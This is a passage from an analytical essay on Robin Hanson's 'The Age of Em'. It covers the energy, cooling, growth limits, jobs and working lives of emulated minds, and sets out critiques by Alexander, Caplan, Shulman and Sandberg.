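In the same Slate Star Codex review, Alexander himself objects that an economy can sell everything it makes and still have no purpose. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother drives one of the cars to take her child to football practice. He then imagines that robots replace the workers, and software replaces the inventor and chief executive. Banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the shareholders, and mining companies that need batteries for trucks replace the customers.

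Each change raises profits. If every company made the same changes, the economy could go on building mines, railways and robots forever. Alexander writes that it would be "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". He calls this an ascended economy and regards Hanson's world as an early stage of it.

The two-product table describes a small ascended economy, one with no purpose beyond its own growth, so the idea is at least coherent. But someone has to own the companies. A company may belong to a bank or fund, which may belong to another fund, but the chain normally ends with a person, a charity or a government that can spend the profits. An ascended economy therefore needs owners who never spend them.

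Growth could put such owners in charge. Suppose two owners start with equal shares of the two-product economy. One reinvests all her profit and the other spends 40 percent of his. After ten years, her holdings have grown 1,024-fold and his 110-fold, so his share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to about a tenth. The first owner could be a fund whose rules forbid it to pay anything out, and this could happen without anyone planning it. Taxes could prevent it, as could a rule that funds must pay out some of their income.

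Limited resources would also restrain reinvestment in the long run. Once a shortage of land or energy stops the economy from growing, reinvesting profits no longer brings a return. Malthus's landowners were in that position and spent their rent on palaces and armies. A fund that received rent it could not usefully invest would have to spend it or let it pile up.

The economist Anton Korinek questions the idea that spending on machines is only a means to human consumption. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018), he writes that standard economics treats humans as agents who consume and machines as objects that receive investment. He instead treats both as entities that absorb spending to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply services in return. In a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he concludes that an economy could run "of the machines, by the machines,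 and for the machines".

Korinek's scheme counts a mind's electricity as a final use of output, just like a farmer's bread, but that settles only the accounting. Whether anybody benefits depends on whether the minds are conscious and have lives worth living. In a passage Alexander quoted on Slate Star Codex, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a brilliant economy that benefits nobody as "a Disneyland with no children". Emulations are more likely to be able to benefit than battery companies are, since they would think and act like the people they came from. Hanson believes that most of them would think it good to be an emulation.

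Alexander answers that employers would alter the minds. They could give every worker the equivalent of a permanent dose of a stimulant, without side effects on a body, or control the part of the mind that produces pleasure, so that workers were rewarded only for working. He sees almost no interesting difference between a world that used such changes fully and the ascended economy. Hanson's assumption that nobody can redesign a mind beyond small tweaks does little to rule out these changes, because drugs and brain electrodes already do crude versions of both.

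## Whether energy generation would dominate the economy

If emulations spend nearly all their pay on staying in existence, whether energy generation would dominate their economy depends on what "dominate" means. The whole economy could depend on energy even if most spending went on other things, and energy could take most of the spending without employing most of the minds. In rich countries today, for example, everyone depends on food, but most spending and most jobs are in other things.

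### Food and energy today

Every human economy has depended on food. In poor farming societies, food took most of the labour and most of a family's income. In rich countries, farms employ about 2 percent of workers and produce a similar share of output. People need food as much as they ever did, but a few farmers with machines can feed everyone else, and people don't eat much more as they get richer.

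Energy is in a similar position in rich countries. Factories, hospitals and farms would stop without it, but the US Energy Information Administration's *Alaska residents spent three times more on energy than Florida residents* (2025) puts American energy spending at 5.7 percent of gross domestic product in 2023, below the long-term average of 7.0 percent. The share varies a good deal from year to year with prices, and the agency reported a rise from 5.6 percent in 2021 to 6.7 percent in 2022.

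Poorer countries spend a larger share of their output on energy. Agnolucci, De Lipsis and colleagues (2025) compared energy spending with output around the world in *The evolution and implications of national energy cost shares*. Across the 90 countries with complete records, the average share fell from 10.3 percent in 2005 to 8.7 percent in 2015, although energy prices were about the same in both years. The data leave out firewood and dung, so they probably understate how much poor countries depend on energy.

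An emulation on a subsistence wage spends most of its income on upkeep, as a poor farmer does, but a large part of that upkeep is hardware.

### How much the minds would spend

A short formula gives the share of output that would go on energy and cooling for minds:

energy and cooling for minds = wages' share of output × (running cost ÷ wage) × energy and cooling's share of running cost

Wages make up roughly 60 percent of output today. Hanson expects an emulated mind's wage to settle between one and about four times the cost of running it, so running costs would take between about a quarter of the wage and all of it. Energy and cooling make up half of the running cost on reversible hardware run at its cheapest speed, while electricity makes up about 16 percent on 2026 chips.

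| Running cost as a share of the wage | Share of output, reversible hardware | Share of output, 2026 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 15% | 4.8% |
| 91% (wages 10 percent above running cost) | 27% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 30% | 9.6% |

The lowest figure for reversible hardware is close to what Americans now spend on all their energy, and the highest is about four times as much. Even 30 percent is far less than the share that poor farming societies spent on food.

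The 60 percent wage share could be too low, because Hanson expects wages' share of income to rise in an emulation economy. If it reached 80 percent, the top figure for reversible hardware would be 40 percent.

The formula also leaves out the energy that factories use. Hanson thinks the rule for reversible computers would apply to manufacturing too, so firms would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting the factories. Suppose minds cost 60 percent of output to run and factories account for the other 40 percent. Energy and cooling would then take half of each, or 30 + 20 = 50 percent. Some of the 40 percent would go to landowners, patent holders and lenders, so 50 percent is an upper limit if his rule holds.

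The rule is much less convincing for factories than for computers. It works when a machine that runs at half speed uses half as much energy for each item it makes. A furnace uses more energy per item when it runs slowly, because the heat has more time to escape through the walls, and making steel from ore takes a minimum amount of energy at any speed. Factories today also spend far less on energy than on plant. According to EIA, industry accounts for 15 percent of American energy spending, and that share is less than 1 percent of GDP.

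The ceiling could also be too low, because energy and cooling stay at half of running cost only on ideal reversible hardware. If minds ran on ordinary chips that became almost free, those on subsistence wages would spend nearly all their income on energy, and the ceiling would rise from 30 percent toward 60.

### Power stations and plumbing

These figures cover both generating energy and removing heat, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat that must be carried away. In his 2013 post on pipes, Hanson argued that engineers have many ideas for generating energy cheaply and compactly, such as thorium reactors, but few new ones for moving heat. He expected large computer cities to keep pushing cool fluid past the hardware, with most of the cost coming from the pipes and the space they fill.

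If a city becomes twice as wide, long and tall, its volume grows eightfold but its outer surface only fourfold, so twice as much heat must leave through each square metre. Hanson proposes cooling the city with a branching network of pipes, like the airways of a lung. A few large pipes bring fluid in and divide repeatedly until small ones reach every part of the city, and a matching network carries the hot fluid out. Each time the city's volume doubles, the network needs one more size of large pipe, which takes up a fixed extra fraction of the space.

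Suppose cooling pipes fill 30 percent of a city and each doubling of its volume adds 2 percentage points (both figures are invented). A city a thousand times larger has doubled about ten times, so pipes fill 50 percent of it, leaving about 29 percent less room for hardware in each cubic metre. However, economists often find that bigger cities produce more for their size. If output grows as the 1.1 power of the hardware in the city, each cubic metre of the larger city still produces nearly 40 percent more. On this reasoning, cooling does not limit the size of cities, as long as there is a large supply of cool air or water nearby.

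Hanson estimates that pipes would fill about half of a city's volume. His estimate assumes that pipes account for most of the energy-and-cooling budget, which implies that power generation is cheap. If generation took half of that budget, the range for minds on reversible hardware would fall from 7.5–30 percent of output to about 4–15 percent.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that a city's cooling pipes could bring in a slurry of ice and water and take out water close to boiling. Because the ice absorbs heat as it melts and the water then warms to near boiling, a kilogram of half-frozen slurry can carry away about 13 times as much heat as a kilogram of water that warms by 10 degrees. A city that used a gigawatt would need about 1.8 tonnes of slurry a second instead of 24 tonnes of water. The hardware would have to work near 100 °C, and making the ice would cost money.

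### How many minds would supply energy

An industry's share of spending can differ greatly from its share of jobs. In the two-product economy of processors and electricity, power companies received a fifth of the spending and employed a fifth of the minds, but only because both industries used the same mix of minds and equipment. In general,

share of minds in energy = energy's share of output × (wages' share of the energy industry's income ÷ wages' share of all income)

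Suppose energy and cooling take 30 percent of output, and the industry pays 20 percent of its income in wages, compared with 60 percent in the whole economy. Then it employs 30 × 20 ÷ 60 = 10 percent of minds. Counting the minds who make its turbines and pipes would raise the figure.

Solar farms, reactors and pipes need a lot of equipment but few workers to run them, so energy's direct share of jobs would probably be well below its share of spending. Most of the energy jobs would be in construction, because in an economy that doubles every 18 months, more than half of all power stations would be less than 18 months old.

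### If energy cannot keep up

All these estimates assume that anyone can build another power station at about the same cost as the last. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026), a model of energy markets, drops that assumption for wind and solar power. The supply of good sunny or windy sites is fixed, so as developers use up the best ones, each further panel or turbine produces less.

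Owners of good sites can collect as rent the difference between what a panel there earns and what it costs. Suppose a solar panel costs $60 a year wherever it stands, and generates 2 megawatt-hours a year in a desert but only 1 in a cloudy valley. If demand is high enough that somebody builds in the valley, electricity must sell for at least $60 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a desert panel earns $120 a year, and the desert's owner can charge $60 for the space. If demand rises until people also build where a panel generates only half a megawatt-hour, the price rises to $120. The same desert panel then earns $240, and the owner can charge $180.

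Whether energy's share of output rises as well depends on how easily other things can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, firms need the same energy for each unit of output whatever the price of energy, so doubling the price doubles energy's share. At 1, they cut back just enough to keep the share constant. In general, a 1 percent rise in the price raises the share by roughly (1 − elasticity) percent.

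Agnolucci and colleagues estimated these responses using data from up to 133 countries between 1980 and 2019. When energy prices rose by 10 percent, energy's share of output rose by about 8 percent in the same year, which implies an elasticity of only 0.18. In the long run the share rose by 4.8 percent, or by 3.9 percent in the data from 2000 onwards. They attribute the improvement to energy-saving inventions that high prices encouraged. The table applies their estimates to an economy that starts by spending 7 percent of output on energy.

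| | Energy twice as dear | Energy ten times as dear |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | 12% | 47% |
| Long run, 1980–2019 estimate | 10% | 21% |
| Long run, estimate from 2000 onwards | 9% | 17% |

The last column extrapolates the estimates far beyond the price changes they were based on, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a gradual tightening of energy supply would do much less damage than a sudden one. In today's economy, long-run adjustment takes decades because power stations and buildings last that long. An emulation economy would replace or outgrow its old equipment much sooner.

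The hardware that runs the minds could adapt to expensive energy better or worse than today's factories do. An ordinary chip uses a fixed amount of energy per operation, so its elasticity of substitution between energy and hardware is close to 0. Reversible hardware run at the speed that minimizes total cost has an elasticity of exactly 1. If energy became a hundred times more expensive, the hardware and energy bills for the same amount of computing on reversible hardware would both rise tenfold.

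A shortage of energy would make minds more expensive to run without changing energy's share of the bill, at least until unavoidable bit erasures became important. It would change who received the money, however. Most of the half spent on energy would pay for building generators and pipes when energy was plentiful, but much of it would be rent when good sites were scarce. Half of an emulation's pay could then go to energy even though the energy industry employed very few minds, much as landowners in Malthus's time took half the harvest without ploughing.

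### How soon sunlight would run short

A fast-growing economy would meet such a shortage surprisingly soon. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's present energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 8,600 times as much, which is 13 doublings away. The Sun's whole output is about 19 trillion times as much, or 44 doublings. If energy use grows in step with output, these are the times to each limit:

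| Output doubles every | All sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| Month (*The Age of Em*) | 13 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Year | 13 years | 44 years |
| 18 months (Hanson's growth model) | 20 years | 66 years |
| 19 years (2000–2019) | 250 years | 840 years |

The first row is hard to reconcile with Hanson's suggestion that the emulation era would last a year or two. At one doubling a month, that would be 12 to 24 doublings, but Earth receives enough sunlight for only 13, even if panels covered the whole planet and wasted nothing.

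Each tenfold cut in the energy needed per unit of output would allow the economy a little over three more doublings. Fitting 24 doublings into the sunlight that reaches Earth would require cutting energy per unit of output about two-thousandfold. That may be possible for computing, because today's logic gates use tens of thousands of times the theoretical minimum energy. It would be much harder for steel, glass and concrete, which an economy that doubled every month would need in large amounts.

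With nuclear fusion, the supply of sunlight would no longer limit energy generation. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the deuterium in the oceans, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, holds more than twenty million times the energy of all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. Even if energy use grew very fast, the deuterium would last for more than thirty doublings, but the heat from using so much energy would become a problem long before then.

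### Waste heat

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how much an energy-hungry civilisation would warm its planet, apart from any greenhouse gases. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over Earth's surface, it now comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added. A planet radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so extra heat Q per square metre warms it by

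ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

T is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C). S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction that Earth reflects, about 0.3. The 4 appears because Earth's surface is four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun. If all the energy came from fuels, including fusion, the formula would give these results:

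| Doublings of energy use | Heat per square metre | Warming | What Balbi and Lingam associate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 watts | 0.01 °C | |
| 9 | 20 watts | 6 °C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 10 | 41 watts | 12 °C | Large regions too hot for humans to survive |
| 12 | 164 watts | 40 °C | Close to the point where Earth starts losing its water |

An economy that doubled every month would reach the first serious threshold after nine months. The formula probably underestimates the warming, because it ignores changes that the heat causes in the atmosphere. For industrial regions in 2100, it gives 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

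Solar power heats the planet less, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. For perfectly black panels that waste nothing, this extra heat equals 30 percent of the power they supply, so energy use could double fewer than two more times before causing the same warming. Covering the whole Earth with such panels would warm it by about 27 °C. The planet would therefore become unliveable for humans before an economy could use all of its sunlight.

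Emulations might mind warming less than humans would, since their hardware could run near the boiling point of water. Warmer seas would make their cities more expensive to cool, but they would not need crops. Much would depend on whether humans still had enough political power to insist on a limit, or owned enough of the economy to give emulations a reason to please them.

A limit on heat would still allow a very large number of minds. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher considers collecting 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about a million watts for each living person. If computers were as efficient as the brain, which runs on 20 watts, that would power 50,000 minds per person. If each emulation drew 1,750 watts, as it might on 2026 chips, it would power about 570. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, collecting even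 5 percent with ideal panels would warm the planet by nearly 2 °C.

Shulman estimates that space offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat as Earth does. Computers in space could send their results back by radio, so he expects an economy near Earth's heat limit to move its computing there.

### Collectors around the Sun

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. Engineers now usually picture a "Dyson swarm" of separate satellites, since a solid shell would be unstable. In *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?*, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong argued that good automation would make it fairly easy to take Mercury apart and build a swarm from the material. Emulations could supply that automation because they can do any job a human can. If they could gather that much new energy with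 technology close to ours, he wrote, Hanson would not be justified in assuming that present-day economics still applied to their world.

Armstrong himself objected that unforeseen problems tend to make radical changes slower than anyone expects. A reader doubted that emulations would make much difference, because most of the obstacles to building a swarm have nothing to do with a shortage of minds. The reply was that the plan depends on feedback, with early collectors powering the mining that supplies later ones. Once there is some crude way to do every step, emulations can keep the cycle going without humans. Another reader asked why this needed minds when simple robots might do. Defenders answered that unexpected problems constantly arise in factories, and that humans can solve them but the AI of the time could not. AI has improved enormously since then, which weakens the case that emulations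 in particular would make the difference.

The most important disagreement was about what a swarm would overturn. Critics pointed out that resources would still be scarce and people would still buy less of something when its price rose, so they saw a swarm as an ordinary investment with very high returns. Others replied that basic economics would survive, but that Hanson also assumes society stays fairly recognisable through the change, and a sudden trillionfold increase in energy would leave little of it recognisable. They seem right about society, but this does not undermine the argument about wages, because abundant energy would make minds cheaper to run, and copying would then push wages down to the new, lower cost.

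The two sides also differ about speed. In the paper the post relies on, Armstrong and Anders Sandberg assumed that each round of mining and construction would take five years, and estimated that using up Mercury would take 31. If the economy doubled every year, Earth's sunlight would run short after 13 years, and the swarm could take over as the main source of growth. If it doubled every month, the shortage would come decades before the swarm was finished, unless emulations could build it far faster than Armstrong and Sandberg assumed.

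Hanson doubts that emulations would leave Earth soon because space travel is slow, and the delay would also be expensive. In an economy that doubled every month, a machine sent on a six-month voyage would have to earn 64 times its cost on arrival just to match an investment at home. Distance would also divide the economy, because emulations near the Sun could hardly hold a conversation with emulations on Earth. Light takes about eight minutes to travel between them, which a kilo-em would experience as nearly six days.

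These reasons for staying on Earth weaken once it runs short of energy or of capacity to shed heat. Growth on Earth would then slow and returns on investment would fall, so sending a machine on a six-month trip to a sunnier orbit would no longer mean giving up investments that double every month. Hanson's objection explains why emulations would use up Earth's energy first, but it gives them little reason to stay on Earth after that.

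Once the swarm was finished, the energy supply would be fixed again, this time for the whole solar system. As one reader of Armstrong's post noted, the economy could still grow by getting more computing out of each unit of energy. That growth would end at Landauer's limit on ordinary hardware, but it could continue for much longer on reversible hardware, as builders added more and slower processors until they ran out of material.

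## What jobs emulations would do

Until land, energy or cooling ran short, most emulations would work at desks. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, guessed that about 80 percent would do office work in virtual reality and about 20 percent would do physical work through machines, which is close to his estimate for jobs today. Most occupations would have familiar names, but emulations would do them differently because labour would be cheap and employers could copy workers or change their speed.

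### Law, finance and research

Copying minds would make some legal work easier. To find out what a defendant intended on a certain day, a court could question a copy of him saved that day. A police spur could read a suspect's private files, report any crimes and then end, so that nobody remembered the rest. Hanson expects auditors and counsellors to protect secrets in the same way.

He also describes a device he calls a safe. For example, a president might want to start a war for reasons that must stay secret. A copy of the president and a copy of a doubtful citizen enter a sealed computer, where the president's copy explains everything. The computer then outputs only a yes or no from the citizen's copy on whether the reasons are good. A company could use a safe to let a buyer inspect its accounts, though both sides would have to trust whoever built the computer.

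In finance, Hanson expects clans to borrow, invest and accept legal liability as units. He also expects firms and governments to consult prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Experts might lose work to these markets, since an expert from a large clan would often have to judge the work of her own copies. Hanson helped invent prediction markets and was chief scientist at a company that sold software for them, so he may be too hopeful about them.

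Researchers would probably make many small improvements in the course of ordinary work, which is where Hanson says most innovation has come from in the past. To a laboratory scientist running as a kilo-em, a thousand times faster than a human, a 12-hour overnight experiment would seem to take 500 days. She would have to slow down, switch herself off or find something else to do. A mathematician, who has no experiments to wait for, could run as fast as her employer could afford.

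### Cheap workers and expensive tools

Employers buy labour-saving tools when the time saved is worth more than the tool costs. Suppose a tool costs $3,000 a year and saves a tenth of a worker's time. It is worth buying for a lawyer who earns $60,000, because it saves $6,000. If an emulated lawyer earns $11,000, it saves only $1,100, and her employer would do better to hire more lawyers. Emulations would make some tools cheaper too, but a tool's price would fall less than wages if much of it paid for materials or energy.

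For the same reason, emulated programmers would spend longer making their programs run fast. Suppose it takes a programmer 100 hours to cut a program's computing bill by a tenth. At $30 an hour, the work pays for itself only if the bill is more than $30,000. At $3.20 an hour, the hardware cost of an emulation on 2026 chips, it pays for itself if the bill is more than $3,200.

Hanson calls this a "back to the future" moment, because programmers would return to the thrifty habits of earlier decades. It would happen once, and afterwards the costs of programs and programmers would fall together because both would run on similar hardware.

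Programs that must run one step at a time can't use extra processors, so they would seem slower as minds sped up. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a one-second wait would feel like about 17 minutes. Hanson expects programmers to avoid such software and do more of the work in their heads.

Hanson also describes how one person could build a large system. A developer designs the main modules, then splits into one copy per module, and these copies split again to write the parts. Once they have tested their work, most of them end, and one remains to test the whole system. Everyone who writes a part remembers designing the whole, which is impossible in a human team. But Hanson assumes that copies cannot merge their memories, so the last developer would have to rely on notes for whatever the others learned.

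### Why managers would be fast

Most large organisations are hierarchies, and the people at the top spend much of their time in meetings. In Hanson's example, a firm has 341 employees and every boss has four subordinates, so the top three levels contain 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 managers. One emulation running 21 times faster could do all their jobs for about the same computing cost, without the meetings they would have held with each other. His subordinates would speed up during meetings with him.

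Hanson expects firms to be larger and better coordinated than ours. A firm that replaced 21 managers with one would lose some of what the 21 knew between them. A specialist has fewer tasks to coordinate, so extra speed is worth less to her employer.

Hanson's best guess is that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a human. One reason not to go faster is that faster minds notice shorter delays, so they have to be closer together for a virtual meeting to feel natural. Signals have to travel there and back within a person's reaction time, which is about a tenth of a second for a human. Light covers 30,000 km in that time, so two humans can be up to 15,000 km apart.

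| Speed compared with a human | Greatest distance for a natural meeting | Calendar time for one experienced year | Height of a body that feels natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 1 year | 1.7 m |
| 16 | 940 km | 23 days | 11 cm |
| 256 | 59 km | 34 hours | 7 mm |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 9 hours | 1.7 mm |

At a million times human speed, colleagues would have to be within 15 metres of each other.

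Slow minds would have a different problem, which is that their jobs would change before their careers were over. If the economy doubles every month, a kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times faster than a human, experiences about 83 years between doublings, long enough for most of a career. This argument for kilo-em speeds depends on the one-month doubling time in Hanson's book. If the economy doubled every 18 months, as in his growth model, an emulation running only 55 times faster than a human would also experience 83 years between doublings. She could also meet colleagues 270 km away, so typical speeds might be closer to fifty times human speed than a thousand.

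Whatever their typical speed, emulations would probably run faster during leisure than at work. A day off at 720 times a colleague's speed would keep that colleague waiting only two minutes. Since the hourly cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, the day off would cost the same as it would at a slower speed.

### Physical work

The last column of the table is based on how fast limbs can move. A human's limbs can move back and forth at most about ten times a second, which suits a mind that reacts in a tenth of a second. Shorter limbs can do this faster, so a body 16 times shorter would suit a mind that runs 16 times faster. In a body a millimetre or two tall, gravity would seem weak and wind strong.

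An emulation's task would determine the size of its body. Hanson suggests tiny bodies for work in a factory that makes very small parts, and very large ones for steering a supertanker. Because a supertanker responds slowly, its pilot could also run slowly, which would cost less. Emulations who served human customers would run at human speed.

An emulated worker could leave a robot body at the end of a shift, or even for a coffee break, and another could take it over at once, so the body would never need to stand idle. That matters because a body might cost much more than the mind controlling it, especially for slow work.

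### Spurs

Half the cost of running an emulation that works 12 hours a day goes to sleep and leisure. A spur avoids that cost because it can start work rested and end when the job is done, so its work costs half as much. If the ordinary emulation also takes two days off a week, its work costs 2.8 times as much as a spur's. Hanson similarly estimates a factor of two or three, and he expects spurs to do most of the work in the economy, often in tasks that last about an hour.

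The drawback is that whatever a spur learns disappears with it. One of Hanson's examples is a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. Each morning he splits into a thousand copies, each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. The copies have done 14.6 million hours of plumbing, but he remembers only 14,600, about seven years of full-time work for a human plumber.

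Hanson pointed out in a comment on Econlib that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. Employers would keep longer-lived workers in those jobs if the learning made them two or three times as productive as a spur, or if no spur could do the work at all.

Spurs also have to accept that they will end. Hanson compares a spur to someone who takes a drug at a party, knowing that she will not remember the evening. She could believe that she is about to die, or that she will be fine tomorrow and will have forgotten a few hours. He expects competition to favour people who take the second view, whether or not it is correct. Ronald Bailey, in his review of the book for Reason, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, thought that spurs' endings could be a huge source of conflict, although a spur with only enough computing time for its task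 would have little chance to rebel.

### Training, teams and hours

A clan would want its trainees to vary, so that it could copy the best one. Suppose it trains 20 copies of a lawyer in different ways, at $500,000 each, and makes a million copies of the best. If the trainees' productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the best will on average be about 19 percent more productive than the average trainee. The $10 million spent on training adds only $10 to the cost of each copy. The clan would want the million working copies to be predictable, because variation among them would only make it harder for employers to plan.

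Firms would often copy whole teams, partly because copying individuals would disrupt friendships. If your friend split into ten copies, you wouldn't know which to invite to a party, and the one you confided in might be gone by the evening. Hanson suggests that a team of perhaps a hundred or a thousand people would begin together, make most of their friendships and marriages within the team, and end or retire together. He expects this mainly in mass occupations, with colleagues in specialised jobs coming and going more as they do now.

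In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), Hanson predicted that emulations would think of themselves more as members of a particular team than as individuals with special abilities. Caplan, who disputes most of Hanson's social predictions, accepts that copying productive teams would help good firms replace worse ones quickly.

The 12-hour working day has precedents. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, or about six 12-hour days. Low pay would push emulations towards such hours, and employers would choose people who like to work. Hanson still expects emulations to take breaks, because breaks make even well-motivated workers more productive.

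### One lawyer's career

An emulated contract lawyer might have the following career, with invented figures where Hanson gives none. A firm scans her at 25. The first scans would probably destroy the brain and be of people at the height of their careers, but later scans would be of younger people who could still learn easily. Twenty copies of her train for ten years each, which takes less than four calendar days at a thousand times human speed. The best copy joins a team, and the firm makes ten thousand copies of the team.

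Each morning, an emulated mind who drafts contracts makes nine spurs, which are short-lived copies of herself. She and the spurs each draft one contract, then the spurs leave her their notes and end. She can also talk to older copies of herself who have the same job, so she has a good idea of where she will live and how her marriage will turn out.

An emulated lawyer is at her best some time after 50, when she has gained a lot of experience and lost little of her ability to learn. Her clan saves a copy of her at this age and starts most of its new lawyers from it. The profession can then consist almost entirely of people at their peak, without the beginners that a human profession has to include. Hanson therefore expects most emulations to have experienced at least 50 years of life.

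Eventually she finds it hard to learn new kinds of contract, and younger copies with newer training take her clients. Hanson has suggested that a career might last about a century. If she works for 100 years after her training, she retires at 135, about 40 calendar days after her scan.

An emulated worker who costs $10,000 per experienced year to run and earns 10 percent more than that could save half of the difference. Once she had saved $50,000, 5 percent interest would pay to run her at a quarter of human speed indefinitely. She would then experience about a week per calendar month, so if the economy were still doubling every month, it would double every week of her life. She would have trouble checking whether the company running her hardware was keeping its promises, since it could neglect her for months before she noticed.

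### Copies who would die for their lineage

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related copies who would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He called these groups superorganisms, by analogy with ant colonies.

A clan's main advantage is that it can delete members freely. People work much better when they are rested and interested in the task, so a clan could save an emulation in that state, start a copy of her for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might make emulations several times as productive at tasks that take less than an hour. For longer work, the clan could save her again after she had read the relevant documents, and start copies from there.

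A superorganism could also run experiments no school could, such as teaching thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the best and deleting the rest. It could alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most such changes would damage the mind, but a few might improve it.

A third advantage is loyalty. A clan could test one copy exhaustively, then use fresh copies of her and replace them before experience changed their values. These copies could work as police officers, soldiers or treaty inspectors. They would also keep an agreement not to flood the market with copies, even without a court to enforce it. Hanson's account of clan contracts leaves open how such an agreement would hold. However, a thief could still steal a copy and alter her.

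Enough people might be willing to live this way. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might view deletion the way a soldier views death for a good cause. When wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage would let these groups outbid everyone else for hardware. Ordinary workers could then no longer afford to run.

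Much of this resembles Hanson's account of spurs, but Shulman's workers are loyal to their lineage, while Hanson's are mostly loyal to their teams. The economic argument works as long as workers accept being ended, and either kind of loyalty might lead them to do so. The argument is weaker for long jobs that depend on what a worker has learned while doing them, because frequent deletion would erase that knowledge.

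### Caplan's docile workers

Hanson often reasons that because humans behave in a certain way, emulations would too. Caplan objected that this reasoning might fail because employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. He asked why they would not choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", who would serve without complaint. He argued on Econlib (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners need not spend money forcing them to obey.

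Caplan (2016) argued that copying would make slavery work better. Owners who don't know how much each worker can do have a selfish reason to treat workers well. An owner of emulations could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death pressure, record what they achieved, and punish any later copy who did less.

Hanson replied in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, a post on Overcoming Bias. A boss who can see every oarsman on a galley can whip the lazy ones. If he knows only when the ship arrives, he cannot tell laziness from bad weather, and harsher punishment does little good. Testing copies of an emulated lawyer would show her owner how able she was in general, but not what she noticed in a particular contract. If she spotted a dangerous clause and said nothing, the owner might never know. Hanson concluded that workers in complex jobs need good treatment and a share of the gains, as skilled slaves in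 cities often received in the past.

Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly although they feared execution. But a bomb is unusually easy to check, because it either explodes or it doesn't, and most office work is harder to judge.

Hanson said he had read dozens of studies of what makes workers productive and found nothing in favour of robot-like workers. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he reported that personality researchers group docility with passivity. Passive people tend to be more agreeable, which helps in most jobs, but also more neurotic, which hurts. They tend to be less open to new ideas, which matters more in some jobs than in others. These findings come mainly from workers who can quit, so they are weaker evidence about workers who cannot.

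The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey raised a practical difficulty in a comment on Caplan's post. An owner who checked on a kilo-em once a day would see her about once every three years of her life, much as shipowners rarely saw sailors on long voyages. The owner could appoint emulated overseers who ran as fast as the workers, but he would need to be able to trust them. Shulman's method of testing one copy and constantly restarting her might provide such overseers, so Caplan's case is stronger when combined with Shulman's.

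At Hanson's request, Caplan checked five random pages from half of the sections of Hanson's *The Age of Em* and judged the claims on them about 80 percent wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages as misread or not really in dispute, and counted 12 of the other 19, or 63 percent, as disagreements. Six of those came from Caplan's view that emulations would be robot-like, and without them the share falls to 31 percent.

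These six passages are mostly about social life. Caplan thinks that docile emulations would not form clans, argue with each other or make excuses to avoid work. Occupations would change much less than social life, because somebody would still have to draft contracts and steer ships.

Alexander's fear that employers would drug emulations into thinking only about work is a more extreme version of the same objection. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that a wandering mind often finds hidden problems, and that people who focus only on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. These are good reasons for employers to be careful with drugs in creative or managerial jobs, but they are less convincing for a spur that exists for an hour to do one routine task.

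### How much of the detail to believe

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap, was more confident about the economics than the social detail. His *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* described the book as one self-consistent scenario, and warned that each detail added to such a scenario makes it more vivid and persuasive but less likely to be entirely true. If ten independent details each had a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be about 35 percent.

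Hanson put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, in a passage that Sandberg quoted. He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent overall. Sandberg thought the main economic argument, that workers who can be copied like machines would transform the economy, holds regardless of the sociological details. On that view, cheap labour and widespread copying are safer predictions than 12-hour days or teams that retire together.

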